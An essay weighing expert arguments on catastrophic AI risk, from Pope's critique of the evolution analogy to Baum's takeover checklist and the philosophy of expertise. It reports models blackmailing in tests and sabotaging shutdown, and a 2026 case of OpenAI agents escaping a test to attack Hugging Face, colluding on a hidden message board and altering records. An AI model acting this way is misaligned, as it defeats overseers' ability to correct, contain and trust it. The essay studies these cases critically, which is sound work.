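Pope compared evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can choose only the shape of the fuselage before takeoff and don't know where the airport is. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them care about it. A model trained on much of the internet presumably has a concept of what people value.

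Pope then asked what actually happens when someone comes to like ice cream. The person eats some, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the brain strengthens whatever led to the eating. The lesson Pope drew for AI was not to reward it for bad actions. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the rule for updating a model is

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log P(output)

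where P(output) is the probability the model gave to what it produced. If the reward is positive, the output becomes more likely. If the reward is zero, the weights don't change. By this rule, a developer who never rewards theft never directly strengthens theft. Pope admitted that this isn't easy to arrange, because developers often use another trained network to do the scoring, and they don't know exactly what it rewards.

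The objection that bears most directly on the lottery comparison is about how many kinds of mind there are to choose from. Yudkowsky thinks of the possible minds as an enormous space in which human-like ones take up a tiny part. Pope replied that nobody picks from that space at random. What developers can actually get depends on how many learning methods work well, how many large collections of data exist, and how much the results vary between one training run and the next. Pope thought all three were small, and that most of the data would come from people. In one experiment Pope cited, researchers trained a network of about 30 million weights while letting it vary in only 40 directions. (One reader found this so surprising that he suspected a mistake.)

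Yudkowsky replied briefly that the essay was rather long and that Pope should have addressed his written arguments instead of a podcast for beginners. Other readers gave fuller answers. One pointed out that training can only show a learner examples, and two different goals may fit all of them. For our ancestors, "eat what is nourishing" and "eat what is sweet and fatty" led to much the same meals, and the two goals diverged only when foods like ice cream appeared. A developer would have to know in advance which goals to rule out.

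The update rule has the same gap. A model that values honesty and a model that is honest because the scoring procedure catches lies may give exactly the same answers, and so earn the same rewards. The two would behave differently only where nobody could catch a lie.

Another reader argued that even an AI with thoroughly human values might be dangerous. People mostly don't steal from one another, but other people enforce that rule. We treat farm animals much worse than our neighbours, and an AI far stronger than us might see us the way we see those animals.

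I think Pope was right that evolution is too different from gradient descent to show that training will go wrong. But training examples can fit more than one goal, whether or not the comparison with evolution holds. Any learner has this problem. Parents, for example, may be unable to tell whether their child is sorry for what she did or only sorry that they found out. Unintended goals therefore remain a real possibility, but the near certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs more support than an analogy with evolution, such as the human taste for ice cream, can give it.

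Pope described the leading approach as mostly prediction plus a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning, but developers have relied on reinforcement learning much more since then. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, including tricks that fool the scoring procedure, so there are now more opportunities to reward the wrong behavior by accident.

### Human drives and alien ones

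By 2025 there was much more AI behaviour to argue about. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of case that they thought showed AIs steering in "alien directions". One Claude model resorted to blackmail in tests, and another regularly cheated on programming tasks. In a scenario Anthropic had made up, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. The other cases were Grok's MechaHitler episode, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and chatbots that led people into delusion and even suicide.

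In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went through the same list and drew the opposite conclusion. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They argue that everything on the list is distinctly human, that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

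Two months earlier, Clara Collier had made a similar point in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk. She argued that a commercial chatbot that flatters is not alien, because flattery keeps people using a product. She also noted that ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility like Bing's had become extremely rare. Unlike many critics of the book, Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, and she agrees that the methods that tamed a 2023 chatbot may not work on far more capable systems. But she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use Bing as evidence without mentioning that developers largely fixed the problem.

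An AI that is morally like a person could still be dangerous, however. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that a single person who became superintelligent would also be a serious danger, since that person's wishes would differ from everyone else's. Barnett and colleagues reply, in effect, that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent and so can't object to AIs that are morally like people. This may show that Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent, but it won't reassure anyone who would be nervous about both superintelligent people and AIs like them.

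Knowing how training works suggests a simpler explanation for some of these cases. A model may cheat on programming tasks because cheating sometimes earned a reward during training, which researchers call reward hacking. This requires only a flaw in the scoring procedure, not an alien or human drive in the model. But training still produced behaviour that nobody intended, so the explanation supports that step in the case for catastrophe even though it makes the behaviour less mysterious.

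Vaid's experiments also suggest that developers have some control over how a model turns out. Many of the models copied a teammate's cheat after it had been accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. If their training explains this difference, as Vaid suspects, that is some evidence against the claim that the result will be bad "no matter how" developers train a model.

Barnett and colleagues argue more broadly that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it until it said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could dismiss anyone's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

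The comparison with a colleague who hands out cookies is not quite fair. We trust the colleague because we have met many people who bake, and very few of them were poisoners. If the company had put every employee through thousands of trials and kept only those who handed out cookies, we would learn less from the cookies. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what would count as evidence. A reasonable answer is behaviour in situations that the training didn't cover. They say that users put AIs into millions of such situations every day, and that people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

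Readers who defended the book said that its case is logical rather than empirical, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are much more capable. One added that when researchers produce such behaviour early, people dismiss the result because the test was artificial. That does happen, but a theory that predicts good behaviour now and disaster later needs other support in the meantime. If that support is an account of how training works, critics may fairly examine it.

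Collier thinks the book is confused about whether its case depends on how AIs are built. In one chapter, the fact that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them is a reason to expect strange values. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If that argument works, Collier says, the danger comes from superintelligence of any kind, no matter how people built the earlier systems.

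Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that two independent arguments can support the same conclusion. An engineer might expect a bridge to fall because its design is flawed and also because its steel is weak. But then each argument has to be sound on its own, and they can't fall back on the book's general argument whenever facts about today's models are inconvenient. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

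Both critiques also question whether people will get only one chance to correct a superintelligence. Collier says the one-chance claim requires AI to leap from below human level to far above it, and that the book gives this leap two sentences in its introduction. In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on such a leap. Collier still thinks they do, at least if they are meant to show that catastrophe is certain.

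Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of something that nobody could easily switch off but that couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, one day they will all be adults, and they will act together to kill you. This analogy assumes that nothing we learn from young dragons helps with adult ones, and the two sides disagree about that assumption.

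### Models that resisted being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked a lot like a survival instinct. It sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when its instructions had told it to allow it.

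Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote out. The model had instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and its reasoning showed confusion about which mattered more. Sometimes the reasoning treated the shutdown message as possibly the real puzzle. The team therefore changed the wording to see the effect.

With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini went straight ahead with it in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, the figure rose to 84 percent. When they also said that this took priority over everything else, it was 100 percent. Gemini still complied every time when the team told it that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, made no attempt to resist in 500 runs each.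 (The figure of 7 percent makes Gemini look worse than it was, since the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early.)

A model with a perfect score in 1,000 runs may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 0.3 percent of the time therefore has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score in 1,000 runs, but it would fail about 3,000 times in a million runs. Nanda's team acknowledged that more runs, or a slightly different test, might bring the resistance back.

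Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but these did not stop the resistance in every model. When Nanda's team tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs, which they took as further evidence of how sensitive models are to wording. The two groups disagreed less than it seemed, though, as a Palisade researcher said that they had never claimed to find a survival instinct and that they agreed with Nanda that the models resisted largely to finish the task.

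The remaining disagreement was over how reassuring this was. One critic said that a model which avoids being switched off so that it can finish its maths problems is doing exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and needs no instinct to do it. A member of Nanda's team replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If the model obeys a typed rule that overrides its task, developers have a powerful and possibly dangerous tool, but a model with a lasting goal of its own would be much worse. The critic thought that a model could work out anew in each conversation that staying on is useful, and that nobody can write rules in advance for every similar situation.

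Unclear instructions don't explain every result of this kind either. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, also from 2025, most of the models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the only threat was replacement by a model with the same aims. Explicit instructions not to blackmail didn't reliably stop them. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a wish for self-preservation, bad reasoning and doubt that the situation was real.

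Nanda's team removed one piece of evidence for the claim that training gives models a will to survive, but did not affect the general argument about means and goals. Nanda specializes in the inner workings of models, but the team didn't need to examine any weights for this. They changed the instructions, counted the outcomes and read what the model wrote. An outsider with access to the models and enough patience could have done most of it.

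### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing for their ability to hack had left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing where it came from. The immediate damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the incident the first real case of people losing control of an AI.

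People who looked at the details objected to the word "rogue". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safety limits to see what they could do, and that the models weren't pursuing a goal of their own choosing. The models broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test, to get a better score. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Mitchell also blamed the people who had set up the test. The Los Angeles Times columnist who quotes her wrote that the guardrails would have prevented the attack if they had been left on.

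Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, came close to saying that warnings about advanced AI require understanding how the models work. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she wrote that people who talk of lost control "lack critical skills" to tell autonomy from a faulty reward function in an AI doing a task it was directed to do.

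These details do correct the false picture of a machine that wakes up and longs to be free. But it matters which safeguards were off. OpenAI's announcement said the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to decline requests to hack. A test of hacking needs this, because a model that refuses to hack scores nothing. The reduced refusals help explain why the models were willing to attack something, but not why they attacked a company whose only connection to the assignment was that it had the answers. The cybersecurity researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the model did this "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

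Khlaaf's alternative isn't very reassuring either. A faulty reward function is one of the main ways training could give an AI goals its makers didn't intend. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack under fair conditions, but the models pursued a high score instead.

Two reports in August gave more details, one from OpenAI and one from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate risks from AI. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a secret message board and posted more than 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some tried to hide it by altering the records. At a discussion at Stanford, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said that researchers already knew models took shortcuts, but that the scale was new. The political scientist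 Rob Reich was most disturbed by the deception.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold the story with conspiracies, brave comrades and an agent he compared to Alexander the Great. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that there was no evidence the agents felt anything or understood death, even if one had written the word "sacrifice". She preferred OpenAI's explanation, which was reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorised communication. She is right that this explains the behaviour without assuming any feelings. But altered records mislead overseers whether or not the agents felt anything.

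OpenAI's own view of the incident changed too. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, but now thinks the cause was models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Its August 2026 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, discusses gaps in the safeguards, but also misalignment in training and difficult tasks that offered no "safe exit".

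Technical detail therefore made the incident look less alarming in July and more alarming by September. If the only problem had been poor containment of the test, better containment would have solved it, but a habit learned in training stays with the model wherever it is used. Someone who stopped reading after learning about the disabled safeguards would have known more than most newspaper readers and might still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

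The incident also bears on Pope's 2023 argument that training an AI to have good values isn't like computer security, because there is normally no clever opponent looking for holes in your work. Pope granted that a misaligned AI would be such an opponent, and thought researchers should aim never to create one. Agents that break out of a test and cover their tracks are at least a small example of such an opponent.

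Correction depended on something other than training. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the models' release on schedule. Developers can probably make AI safer by finding and fixing problems, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but only if the company stops to fix them. Knowing about release dates is more useful for predicting whether it will stop than knowing about gradient descent.

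### A checklist for takeover

Baum tried to avoid arguing about superintelligence in general. He took from earlier writing on AI takeover, mainly Bostrom's, a list of characteristics that an AI might need, and compared it with what researchers had published about the LLMs of the time. Six of the characteristics are abilities: to make itself more intelligent, to plan against intelligent opposition, to manipulate people, to hack, to invent technology and to earn money or run an economy. The seventh is having dangerous goals. In simplified form,

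R = P(T) × P(K)

where R is the risk of a catastrophic takeover, P(T) is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities, and P(K) is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. If either is close to zero, so is the risk. Baum didn't put numbers into the formula, because he thought too little was known, and he warned that the seven characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

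In 2024 Baum found large gaps between what LLMs could do and what a takeover would require. They were weakest at planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, like "Alice likes Bob", it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The models did best at manipulating people and at useful work. In one well-known case, an LLM pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to get a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Baum concluded that the probability that the LLMs of the time could take over was low, "perhaps very low".

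Baum's finding on hacking has held up worst. He wrote that LLMs were serving as tools for human hackers and would need further abilities before they could carry out an operation on their own. Two years later, OpenAI's models carried one out. They also escaped constraints, which is one of his own examples of what to worry about, though one could argue that they had only the goal OpenAI gave them, and his specific concern was AIs that hack in pursuit of their own goals. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a misaligned AI might be able to take over the entire internet.

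The finding on planning also looks outdated. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack and tried to conceal it, which is far beyond what a model that can't reverse a sentence could do. But investigators did discover them, and outwitting one company for a while is much easier than outwitting everybody.

Baum described LLMs as research assistants to human scientists. They have since become much more capable in mathematics, as shown by the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. The record is less clear in biology, which matters more for a takeover. Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his team had already found the pattern and revealed it to Claude while using the model as a tool. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication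 and that Claude didn't train on users' conversations.

Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned about self-improvement if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on new ones. A lot of that research is programming, where even LeCun now accepts that AI can do something new.

Baum could argue either way about dangerous goals. An LLM that understood the world might see that taking over the world would help with its task, while one that didn't wouldn't have that idea and probably couldn't take over anyway. Of the seven items on the list, this is the only one for which facts about training are essential, since anyone can check the other six by watching what the models do. It is also the item that Pope and Yudkowsky's defenders disagree about.

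Baum's method has held up better than his findings. He advised governments to watch for changes in the seven characteristics and, if warning signs appeared, to consider tougher measures, such as halting development until the danger was resolved. By that standard, the case for tougher measures is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2024. He was wary of simply asking experts how likely a takeover is, because there may be no experts on that question.

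## Who counts as an expert on catastrophic risk from AI

Baum suspected that nobody is an expert on how likely an AI takeover is, yet people on both sides keep appealing to experts. Brooks dismissed the people giving warnings on the grounds that they didn't work in AI, while the Center for AI Safety advertised the signatures of Hinton and Bengio, who did. Both sides assumed that we know what makes someone an expert on this subject.

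In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) asked why anyone should value scientists' advice above other people's on public questions, such as whether it is safe to eat British beef. Governments usually have to decide such questions before the scientists agree. Collins and Evans answered that advice should carry more weight when it comes from people with experience of the subject, with or without a certificate, and that only small groups have this experience. They give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster landed in 1986. The farmers had no training in radiation, but they knew how their sheep grazed and could have prevented some of the government scientists' mistakes.

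Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A review in American Scientist gives Collins himself as the prototype of someone with only interactional expertise. He studied physicists who were searching for gravitational waves until he could pass for one in conversation, though he couldn't run their experiments or work through their mathematics. In one test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions in writing, and nine specialists tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

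Machine learning engineers have contributory expertise in training models, and interpretability researchers have it in working out what the trained weights do. Security specialists know how intruders get into systems and how containment fails. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, that knowledge would have been more useful than knowing how attention mechanisms work. Policy staff know how to write a rule that an inspector can enforce. They usually need only interactional expertise in machine learning, enough to question an engineer and notice an evasive answer.

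Alignment theorists such as Yudkowsky, who study what artificial agents would want and whether people could correct them, are harder to classify. They don't train leading models, so they have at most interactional expertise in that work. They do contribute to their own field, which produced the idea of instrumental convergence. But unlike the farmers, who had experience with actual sheep, the theorists have never observed a superintelligence and have experience only with arguments about one.

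The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) distinguishes strong experts from weak ones. A strong expert has an unusually large number of true beliefs about a field's main questions and the skill to answer new ones. A weak expert knows the evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers make of them, even if the expert's own answer is wrong. Nobody can show that they are a strong expert on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because the question is still open. But anyone willing to do the reading can become a weak expert, and it seems fair to expect that of people who make claims about the subject.

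### The quiz at the Washington conference

Two programmers at a Washington conference on AI policy asked Yudkowsky how transformers worked. He said it would be a lot easier to explain with a whiteboard, then began describing in beginner's language how a transformer "calculates queries, keys, and values" for each token. He went on for some time before they managed to interrupt. He writes on If Anyone Builds It that he was "a bit worried" to hear that he was the first to pass their test.

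The question tests whether someone knows the design of one important part of an LLM. Collins and Evans later ranked kinds of knowledge, and a set of reading notes, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), summarises the ranking. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, a fact short enough to fit on a beer mat that doesn't enable anyone to do anything. Knowing how the bishop moves, for example, doesn't make someone a chess player. Next come a popular understanding of the subject and a knowledge of its technical papers, followed by the two kinds of real expertise. A sentence about queries and keys ranks near the bottom, and a policy adviser could learn it quickly. Yudkowsky's longer explanation, which satisfied two practitioners, is better evidence. But a person can learn how the transformer works from papers without learning which results engineers take seriously, and the programmers would have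 needed a proper conversation with him to find out whether he knew that.

Failing the quiz is therefore more informative than passing it. Someone who works full time on AI policy and can't say anything about transformers probably hasn't spent much time talking to engineers. But that person might still be an expert at inspecting chip factories or drafting treaties. Yudkowsky says he would feel more optimistic about a group of dozens of policy workers if at least one of them could sketch the matrices. That standard is sensible because members of a group can ask one another.

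Other questions would have suited the people at the conference better. For example, suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. What happens if developers use less computation for training and more for long chains of thought when the model is in use? An adviser could answer that without knowing what a query vector is, but would need to understand the difference between training and inference and why it matters.

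*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that most of the AI experts it surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so engineers at an AI company might also struggle to explain the idea.

The quiz worked only because the programmers already knew the answer. A journalist who heard Yudkowsky explain queries, keys and values could not have told whether his explanation was correct.

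### Which field the question belongs to

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, thinks people often consult the wrong experts. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) he points out that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch, such as computer vision. He also says that knowing how to develop AI doesn't make someone an expert in making it safe, just as "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert."

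In software, writing a program that works is a different skill from finding the input that breaks it. But a security specialist can prove her skill by breaking into something, and nobody can prove in the same way that they are good at predicting catastrophes. People also tend to take up AI safety because they are already worried. Similarly, specialists in philosophy of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, partly because believers are drawn to the subject. If only safety researchers judge the risk, the choice of judges largely determines the answer.

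*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) takes up the reverse complaint, that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk. It replies that people who don't code can easily understand the effects of an AI failure, and that programmers have blind spots of their own. The first reply is true, but it doesn't address how likely a failure is. Anyone can understand what would happen to a hospital if its power failed, but estimating the chance of an outage takes someone who knows about the generators.

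Gary Marcus says people who predict extinction also need to know about war and institutions. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thinks most insiders who predict doom know very little about the areas they expect it to come from. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, and Marcus says some of his claims are outside his expertise. Most accounts of extinction involve a war, a disease or a failure of government, and in three years at AI companies a person learns little about how generals or health ministries respond to an attack.

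In another essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says doomers treat politicians as game pieces that will respond sensibly to a careful argument. Mock thinks they don't account for bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. Marcus gives the example of Pete Hegseth, who heads the US military establishment. When Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that no human controls, Hegseth got a contract from Altman instead.

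The example supports Mock's point about politics, but it hardly makes AI look safer. Someone who knew a lot about governments might be less confident than Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could defeat them, and less confident than LeCun that they would stop a company from building something dangerous. So a forecaster's ignorance of institutions is a reason to trust their estimate less, but not a reason to think the risk is lower than they estimate.

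In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) calls a question hybridized if answering it properly takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is the question of what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers have all worked on. Whether AI will cause human extinction is an even more hybridized question. Engineers know most about what training does to a model's goals, biologists know whether a pathogen could reach everyone, and someone who has studied how companies behave under pressure may be the best judge of whether they would halt a release.

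### Trespassing in both directions

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts in one field who pass judgement in another, where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

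This question spans several fields, so almost everyone who answers it confidently is making claims outside their own. Hinton goes into biology and military history if he says how likely people are to die out, and Yudkowsky goes into machine learning when he says what training will do to an AI's goals. LeCun went into zoology when he used orangutans as an example. The AI researcher David Krueger describes another case in *Facing ai extinction*. He writes that AI researchers were too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant when they raised concerns about extinction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

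Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to add. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they say they don't need to know which weapon a superintelligence would use, because they know who would win. Ballantyne warns that people easily dismiss fields they don't work in, and that finding out whether a field is irrelevant usually takes considerable effort. In this case the other field is at least partly relevant, since Vermeer's team found that the choice of weapon makes a large difference to whether anyone survives.

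Trespassers, who judge questions outside their own field, might also argue that evidence from their field settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why the experts still disagree if it does. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics would need a very good answer to that question to justify saying that people will always be in charge of their technology.

Ballantyne expects trespassers' most common defence to be that their skills carry over. He reports psychological research on when skills do. In one experiment, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. When its depth changed, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than those who hadn't. But the new task was very similar to the old one, and skills transfer less well as tasks become less alike. In another study, experimenters slipped an odd question in among ordinary maths problems: if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats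 on a ship, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the pupils gave a number. One who had answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this.

AI experts, too, can rely on what they know when it doesn't bear on the question. An engineer who has spent twenty years fixing bugs may assume that a misaligned AI is one more bug to fix, and a theorist who has spent as long thinking about ideal agents may see early signs of a takeover in a chatbot's muddled reply about being shut down.

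Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually lower their confidence unless they first acquire the missing expertise. He objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions. His advice therefore affects the strongest claims most, such as Yudkowsky's near certainty and LeCun's statement that he isn't worried about extinction at all. Someone who says only that the risk deserves attention can follow the advice without revising that claim.

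Experts can also make conditional claims. A biologist can say what a certain pathogen would do if released, and an engineer can say whether a model could help design it. Neither has to estimate the chance of extinction alone. Better still, they can work together, because a colleague from the other field can check whether an answer makes sense in that field. Ballantyne compares such collaboration to having a right of way across someone else's land.

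*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* reads his essay as a long argument that people should stay within their own fields, and asks who gets to decide where those fields begin and end. That is hard to settle in this dispute because Brooks counts the people who build AI as experts, while Yampolskiy counts the people who study AI safety, and each man's definition excludes many of the people who disagree with him.

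In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing on another field is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, as long as the trespasser has relevant skills and evidence and knows whom to defer to. Deferring here means taking other people's opinions very seriously, but not necessarily adopting them. By that standard, Yudkowsky and Soares are free to write about machine learning without working in it, but they should carefully consider objections from people who know more about training.

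### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people who have to form a view on catastrophic risk from AI will never be experts on any part of it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, their interests, their track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and how competent other experts think each of them is.

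An expert's argument normally contains many statements that only another expert can check, but anyone can assess much of the dispute about AI. A reader can judge whether an ice cube is a good model for a superintelligence, or whether a love of power is peculiar to social animals. Claims about how reinforcement learning shapes a model's goals are much harder to judge. For those, Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert keeps producing rebuttals and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although a good debater can create the same impression. This test doesn't always help here, because neither side has been very conscientious about replying. Examples are Brooks's handling of Musk's point about future AI and Yudkowsky's handling of Pope's long critique.

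Degrees, jobs and prizes reflect what other experts think of someone's competence. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, so it can't help us choose between them, and they didn't win it for forecasting.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, many of the people close enough to the field to know much about it have money or a reputation at stake, so excluding everyone with such an interest would rule out too many of them.

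Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Laypeople can't calculate when the next eclipse will be, but they can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so laypeople have to rely on the same experts' smaller predictions.

The agreement of other experts is easy to count and easy to misread, because it matters a great deal whether they reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some warning is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then endorses the warning, and the reader believes this expert is twice as likely to endorse a true warning as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the endorsement doubles the odds. If three such experts endorse it independently, the odds double three times:

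1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47 percent

If the second and third experts are only repeating the first, the odds double once:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent

Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree with the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right. So if he sides with the first expert 80 percent of the time, regardless of whether the first is right, his agreement still adds nothing. In many real cases, agreement adds some evidence, but less than an independent judgment would. If the second and third experts do a little checking, so that each one's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.2, the reader should end up at about 24 percent.

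In September 2026 the public heard from several such witnesses within days. Coxon gave his warning, Hubinger backed him with a figure of more than 10 percent, and Prospect reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable". Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company, where they presumably heard many of the same arguments. Hinton was not simply echoing them, since he had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Together they probably count for more than one independent witness but fewer than three. Goldman accepts, though, that an expert who hears another's reasons, looks hard for flaws and ends up agreeing has added some evidence.

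An expert's lack of worry also counts for less if it came from colleagues. Krueger knew the arguments about AI and extinction before 2012, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not being concerned. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. The field had been through several rounds of hype, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. If he is right, a thousand researchers may have been unworried largely because their colleagues were, and a layperson who counted them as a thousand independent opinions would have been badly misled.

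### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and people who know nothing about it to be afraid. In earlier work on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, he had found that the people who built them knew how shaky some of the claims about accuracy were. People who were committed to the missiles but hadn't built them were more certain, and outsiders who opposed the whole enterprise were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the line starts fairly high with the makers, dips for the committed users (the certainty trough) and climbs again for the outsiders.

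Andreessen Horowitz's claim about the black box fits the pattern very well, because the investors were more certain than the interpretability researchers. LeCun fits less well, since he has built neural networks for decades and isn't worried about extinction.

One problem with a graph that has a single line for uncertainty is that people can be certain or uncertain about different things. The missile builders had doubts about whether the product would do what its supporters said. Amodei has few doubts that AI will become extremely powerful, but many about whether anyone understands it well enough to control it. Yudkowsky has never built a leading model and is more certain than almost anyone, but he is certain of failure.

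Makers can also be poor judges of their own work. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. Similarly, anyone who asked a chatbot whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger could discover a mistake that its developers hadn't fixed. Lahsen also found it hard to say who was a maker and who was a user. That distinction is hard to draw at AI companies too, because an engineer who prepares training data may know little more than a customer does about the rest of the model.

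Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable as commentators. Lahsen's findings give this argument a little support, but MacKenzie's count against it, because the people who built missiles were more alert to the missiles' faults than supporters of the missiles were. Ball's argument would also apply to some of the best-known sceptics, including LeCun.

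### Citing experts only when they agree

A lay reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* admired its clarity but complained about how it treats experts. The reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes cite prominent scientists to show that the danger is widely acknowledged, but elsewhere describe the whole field, including people who work on AI safety, as naive or reckless. The reviewer thought this looked like special pleading.

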